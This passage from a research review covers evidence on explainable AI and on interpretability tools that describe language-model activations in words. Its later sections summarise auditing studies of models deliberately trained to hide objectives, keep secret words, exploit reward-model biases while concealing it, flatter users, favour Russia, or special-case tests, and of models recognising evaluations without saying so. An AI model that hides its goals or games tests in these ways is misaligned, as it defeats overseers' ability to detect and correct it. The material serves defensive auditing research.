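The brackets give 95% confidence intervals. On the scale above, explained advice improves decisions by about five percentage points, and about one of those points comes from the explanation.

Schemmer and colleagues had only 999 participants for the comparison with the AI's answer alone, so their estimate was compatible with a moderate benefit or a moderate harm. Haag had 7,706, enough to make almost the same estimate statistically significant. *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Haag, 2024), an intermediate version with 14 articles, also found 0.09. The similar estimates are reassuring, although eight of the nine articles in the 2022 analysis are also among the 27 in Haag's larger one.

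Even one percentage point may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, for example from an unclear method of assigning people to groups or from excluding many participants afterwards. The estimated benefit of explanations was 0.05 in low-risk studies, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in high-risk studies. Without the high-risk studies, the overall estimate fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant.

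An average this small could still include explanations that help a lot in some situations and do harm in others. The studies varied more than chance would predict, but a few comparisons produced most of the variation. When Haag removed five outlying comparisons, the rest agreed fairly well, and the estimate was almost unchanged at 0.10.

### Does the kind of explanation matter?

Advocates of semantic explanations could accept these results but argue that researchers have mostly pooled studies of the wrong kind of explanation. Haag compared three kinds, again with the AI's answer alone as the baseline. The effect was 0.11 for explanations that mark or rank the important parts of the input, such as heatmaps and highlighted words, 0.07 for similar examples, and −0.02 for counterfactuals. These differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.49).

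This is weak evidence against semantic explanations, because the analysis hardly includes any. It has no category for concepts. One of the 27 articles, on identifying wild bees, tested a concept explanation, but Haag used only the group that saw example images. Haag also kept the similar plates from the experiment on fat content but left out the list of recognised ingredients. The inclusion rules excluded every study in which people predicted the model's output or in which the same people tried several kinds of help, as the dermatologists and sonographers did. The earlier meta-analysis doesn't settle the question either, because only two of its nine articles used images and it counted a bare confidence rating as an explanation.

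The category for heatmaps and highlighted words is also very broad. It includes both a heatmap over a mushroom and a ranking of a borrower's characteristics, so averaging could hide a real difference between showing where a model looks and showing what it perceives. In two image experiments that Haag summarises, one on naming objects and dog breeds and the other on judging whether mushrooms are edible, similar examples helped people more than heatmaps did. This is mildly encouraging for semantic explanations, since examples at least display content. However, the confidence interval for examples in general runs from −0.14 to 0.27, which is consistent with either a useful benefit or none.

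The pooled evidence makes it less likely, absent direct evidence, that semantic explanations improve decisions, but it does not refute the claim. Researchers had plausible arguments for heatmaps, examples and counterfactuals too, and on average none of them improved decisions much beyond the AI's answer alone.

### Explanations that make an answer cheap to check

A more promising reply is that an explanation helps when it makes the answer easier to check. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI against what they would gain. In the simplest version, checking is worthwhile if

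$$c < e\,b$$

where *c* is the cost of checking, *e* is the chance that the AI is wrong and *b* is the value of correcting an error. If the AI errs one time in five and a right answer earns 50 cents, checking is worth up to 10 cents of effort. An explanation that takes as long to verify as the task takes to do leaves *c* where it was, so people will go on accepting the AI's answer unchecked. The researchers think that many earlier experiments used explanations of this sort.

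In five experiments, 731 people had to decide which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its route passed through a wall, so anyone who traced it could discover the error.

The highlighted route made no clear difference in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares. In mazes of 50 by 50 squares, which are very tedious to solve by hand, people with the route accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the suggested exit. In an unplanned analysis, they also chose the right exit more often. In another experiment, participants read the same route as a list of directions ("left, up, right"), which they had to trace through the maze themselves. They accepted more wrong answers than people with the highlighted route, and about as many as people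 with no explanation.

The researchers then made errors even easier to spot by turning the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct maze earned them 50 cents than when it earned them one cent.

This is the best experimental evidence that explanations can reduce over-reliance, and it fits some of the other results. Comments on each option of a law-school question give readers something to check against the text, whereas a heatmap over a visual puzzle shows which parts of the image the network was sensitive to but gives no reasoning step to check.

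However, a route through a maze is an unusual explanation because it proves the answer. If the line reaches the exit without crossing a wall, the exit is correct, even if the route does not reflect the AI's computation. In this case there was no computation to reflect. A display of what a network has recognised seldom proves the network's answer. If it lists "hooked beak", a person can easily check whether the bird has one, but she still needs to know which species have hooked beaks.

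Naming what a model has recognised may not save people any effort in checking its answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues give the example of an AI that estimates the calories in a photographed meal and lists the ingredients. To check the total, a person has to guess the calories in each ingredient and add them up, which is about as much work as estimating the total directly. The list would be most useful when the AI has misread the photograph, for instance by naming an ingredient that is plainly not on the plate, but it would do little to reveal a wrong calorie estimate for food the AI recognised correctly.

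## Descriptions in words of what a language model represents

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each token, every layer computes a list of numbers, often several thousand long. This list, called an activation, is the model's latent representation at that point. It can encode things that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer, such as a guess about the user's native language. Since at least 2024, researchers have trained other models to describe activations in English. With these descriptions, a developer would not have to interpret a heatmap or work out what a set of example images has in common.

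### Asking questions about an activation

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer questions about activations. An oracle starts as a copy of the model it will examine. Its prompt contains a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?", and some placeholder tokens. At each placeholder, the researchers add an activation *v* from the examined model to the oracle's own activation *h* in an early layer:

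$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

The fraction has the same direction as *v* but a length of 1. Multiplying it by the length of *h* makes the added vector as long as *h*. The oracle answers in ordinary English.

The training set had about a million examples with known answers. Some were questions about instructions the examined model had received, others were yes-or-no questions about a text, and the rest were tasks of predicting the words just before or after the activations. The researchers then tested the oracles on models trained to keep secrets, none of which had been used in the oracles' training. Each of 20 models gave hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads a model's internals.

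An auditor can also try to draw out a model's secrets without reading its activations, by beginning the user's next message with words like "The secret is" and letting the model finish it. The oracles matched or beat the best such method on two of three kinds of secret.

Karvonen and colleagues warn that oracles often guess wrong and that they answer even when they have little evidence. As with TCAV, somebody also has to think of the right question to ask.

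### From an activation to text and back

A natural language autoencoder needs no question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed the method at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. It uses two networks, both adapted from the model under study. The verbalizer *V* turns an activation *h* into a description *z* of a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor *R* reads only the description and tries to produce the original activation. Training reduces the average error of this round trip:

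$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2, \qquad z \sim V(h)$$

Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* argues that nobody can check a description of an activation directly, because nobody knows what the activation encodes. But researchers can check whether the description contains enough information to rebuild the activation.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning: it writes several descriptions of an activation, and training makes it more likely to produce the ones that lead to a good reconstruction. The researchers express success as the fraction of variance explained:

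$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{L}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. If always guessing the average gives an error of 10 and the reconstructor's error is 3, the score is 0.7. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective does not require readable English, so the researchers first trained both networks on summaries of text passages. Another Claude model had written these summaries as guesses at what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each passage. The researchers also penalised the verbalizer for drifting too far from the style of the summaries.

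Perception Visualization uses a similar round trip when it rebuilds an image, since part of its loss compares the original latent representation with the one the rebuilt image produces. It makes this comparison using the network being explained, whose settings stay fixed. The reconstructor here, however, learns together with the verbalizer, so the two could develop a private code that people would misread. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for such a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so they found little evidence of one.

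Copying the input is less of a danger than with images, because a description has fewer than 500 tokens and many of the training passages were longer. Invention is at least as great a danger, because the verbalizer is a complete language model and can infer things that the activation does not encode.

The method has helped its developers find the cause of a real fault. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language, such as Russian. In one conversation, the descriptions mentioned Russian before the user had written "vodka", the only obvious hint of Russian. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a response left in the original language, and they later found such examples. As with the heatmaps that revealed a gender stereotype about doctors and nurses, the investigators had developed the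 method themselves, and nobody tried to find the cause without it.

### Does the description only repeat the prompt?

A description can be accurate and still reveal nothing about the model, because the same information may be in the prompt. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tested this on two predecessors of the current tools. Existing benchmarks included questions such as which currency is used in a country named in the prompt. A verbalizer trained to read the activations of the language model Llama answered correctly 64% of the time on average, as did an ordinary Llama that was given only the prompt and the question.

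Li and colleagues then trained a model on made-up facts about invented people, such as their favourite foods. The verbalizers had not been trained on these facts and got none of them right. The researchers also did the reverse, training only the verbalizer on the facts. It then gave the answers it had been trained on in 12% to 45% of cases, depending on the attribute. The model it was supposed to describe had not been trained on these facts, so the answers evidently came from the verbalizer's own training.

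The newer tools do somewhat better when the answer is not in the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues report that, in a similar test where the prompt contained only an invented person's name, oracles for open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with 5% without training. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activations from those of its secret-keeping version and described the difference. This recovered the secret word for most of the models.

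Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked whether descriptions can reveal something that a model represents but does not report. They had a small model, Qwen3-8B, judge a blogger's age group, the period when a book was written, and an essay writer's native language. Qwen was more accurate with descriptions of its own activations than with the text itself for almost all of the 32 ways they asked.

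This is good evidence that the descriptions contain something useful, but it is unclear where all of it comes from. Claude Opus 4.8, a much more capable model, did far better than Qwen from the text alone, so the text contained clues that a more capable model could use. The verbalizer was also first trained on examples written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, so it may have learned some of these inferences from Claude rather than reading them from Qwen's activations.

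### Identifying an activation without explaining it

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (October 2026), the philosophers of technology Šekrst and Geld object to the training objective. They imagine a description that makes two claims about an activation: that it responds to words like "sorry", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first claim to find the right activation, so the second could be false without making the reconstruction any worse. A good reconstruction score therefore shows that a description identifies an activation, but not that it correctly explains what the activation does.

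Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted individual claims from descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but false claims on a related subject also helped it. All the claims they tested were about the input text, not the model's processing.

Other experiments can test what an activation does. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description of its activation at the end of that line suggested a plan to finish with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse and changed the related words to match. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the model's activation. When the added difference was large enough, "rabbit" disappeared and the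 model most often ended on "mouse" or "house", although the researchers put the success rate at only about 50%. This supports the description independently of the reconstruction score.

It is harder to check whether a model has recognised that someone is testing it. The researchers sampled 50 tokens from each conversation and looked for descriptions that mentioned a test. They found at least one in more than 5% of conversations on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in its own words. They also found one in 4% of ordinary coding sessions. More realistic prompts tended to lower the rate. Šekrst and Geld accept that something in the model distinguishes tests from real use, but it could be a response to artificial wording or a benchmark's format. In that case, more realistic prompts would also have lowered the rate.

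More broadly, they argue that the recommended safeguard, checking a description by other means, is least available for hidden motives, which are what auditors most want to find. They propose reporting claims about an activation's role separately and marking them as untested until someone has changed the activation and observed the model's behaviour.

If descriptions explain a model's behaviour, they should help people predict it. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Would this change your answer?*, using behaviours that arose without special training. For example, the model Gemma misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma made the error in 1 of 30.

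An AI predictor saw a conversation and a proposed edit to the prompt, and estimated whether the edit would change the model's behaviour. Its predictions were no better with activation oracles, natural language autoencoders or sparse autoencoders than with the conversation alone. The result held with predictors from three companies.

The tools' output almost always mentioned both the feature the edit targeted and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. The autoencoder's descriptions explicitly stated the cause for 0.6% of the edits that changed behaviour. Šekrst and Geld would expect this. These results do not show that the tools are useless, because the predictor could already work out a good deal from the conversation, and the same kinds of tool have helped AI agents find secrets planted in a model.

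### Fewer false claims and vaguer text

Some false claims are easy to catch, as when the verbalizer named a chronicle that a passage about Korean historical records did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that claims were more often true when they recurred at neighbouring tokens. The rate of false claims stayed roughly level throughout training.

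Bazzani and Mossing reduced it by adding a second reward. Claude Opus 4.8 compared each description with the text and with several possible continuations, then gave it a score *s* from 1 to 9 for accuracy. The verbalizer's reward became, in simplified form,

$$r = -\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2 + \beta\,\frac{s-5}{4}$$

A score of 9 adds *β* to the reward and a score of 1 subtracts it. Fifty extra training steps with this reward made the descriptions' checkable claims substantially more accurate. The main drawback was that the descriptions became less likely to mention concepts the researchers had injected into the activations.

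Using the same reward throughout training produced vague text. One passage described a Korean language event with Cornell gift cards as prizes. The ordinary verbalizer wrongly placed the event at Berkeley and at Loyola in Chicago. The verbalizer trained with the extra reward from the start described a "likely university setting", which avoided the error but told the reader little.

The judge also gave no credit or penalty for claims about the model's inner state, because it could not check them. Descriptions may therefore become more accurate about the text but stay just as unreliable about the model's processing, which is what a developer wants to understand. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) instead tries to reduce false content by reconstructing the source text from the activation, then having a separate model answer questions using only that text. This should leave less room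 for invention, but the developer again learns mostly about the prompt.

More training does not reliably help either. Bazzani and Mossing tracked their test scores over 500 training steps, and all of them rose sharply in the first 100. After that, the verbalizer got worse at revealing when a book was written and which technique might have produced the answer to a maths problem, even though reconstruction kept improving. It kept getting better at revealing secret words for most of training. The researchers suggest that training may replace details useful to an auditor with details more useful for rebuilding the activation.

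They also gave the verbalizer activations from many layers and from earlier tokens. With these changes and the short period of extra reward, the verbalizer beat the original on most tests. It did not get better at showing whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, which is the closest of their tests to explaining why the model did something. The activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint.

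### Looking for a hidden objective

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) created a fault for human auditors to find. They trained a Claude model on invented documents about reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. The documents described 52 supposed biases of these programs, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of these biases and conceal that it was doing so.

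Four teams of people tried to discover the model's objective, and three succeeded. Their methods included sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to make the model reveal its objective, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only converse with the model and had no access to its internals or training data.

The game shows that people can use such tools to find an unknown fault, but it doesn't show how much the explanations contributed, because the successful teams could also search the incriminating documents. In a later version, AI auditors succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on those documents and failed with one trained on other text, according to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. This suggests that the documents mattered a great deal and that the tool may have worked partly as a search engine for the training data.

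Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the same task to an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. With a natural language autoencoder, the agent could find the root cause without access to the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then found this described in the autoencoder's output as a known bias of reward models.

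Some conditions were favourable. The researchers read the layer where earlier work had located the relevant feature, and an autoencoder for a later layer produced no mention of reward models. They also extended the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model. When the agent could search only the first stage's training data, which included the documents about the biases, the search worked well by itself and the descriptions added nothing. When it could also search the data from the later stages, the descriptions raised its success rate.

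### AuditBench and its AI investigator

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended the test from one model with one secret to 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring Russia's interests. The investigator was again an AI agent, this time based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, usually had one extra tool, and submitted ten guesses at the end. An audit succeeded if any guess was right.

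| Extra tool | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of a reply, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Pushing the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

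The three best tools need no access to the model's internals. Tools that use the internals, including activation oracles and sparse autoencoders, helped mainly with models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had been trained less thoroughly against confessing. They raised success on these models from 40.2% to 46.9% on average, but lowered it by almost four percentage points on models trained more thoroughly against confessing.

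Results for individual models were sometimes much better. One model had a hidden bias against AI regulation. The agent discovered it in 1 of 16 attempts by chatting with the model, in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, and in 14 with an activation oracle. But it succeeded 15 times with each of two of the tools that need no access to the model's internals.

Sheshadri and colleagues also found that tools that did well when tested alone could still fail to help the investigating agent. Sometimes the agent hardly used them. It never tried plain text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it without a helper. Noisy output also led the agent to pursue wrong hypotheses. In other cases it had the right evidence but failed to interpret it. For example, one model cheated on programming tasks by writing code that fitted only the known tests. A sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and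 output formats of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

People have had similar trouble with explanations. For instance, they noticed that a network reacted to cars but were no better at choosing between two networks. An agent's failures are only indirect evidence about people, though. A human expert might see sooner why a strange feature matters, while an agent can read far more descriptions without getting tired.

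The four teams in the 2025 game were the only human users in these tests of whether the tools help an auditor. AI models acted as investigators, predictors and judges. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read descriptions in their own audits, and two of them graded 186 descriptions and 22 audit reports by hand to check or adjust the automatic graders. Their study did not compare people who had the descriptions with people who did not. One reason for using AI agents is that a person who has learned the secret cannot play the same game again. But tests with AI agents do not show how people respond to fluent text. Written explanations made people follow an AI more often in the experiment by Marusich and colleagues, and an auditor could accept a well-written description of an activation just as readily.
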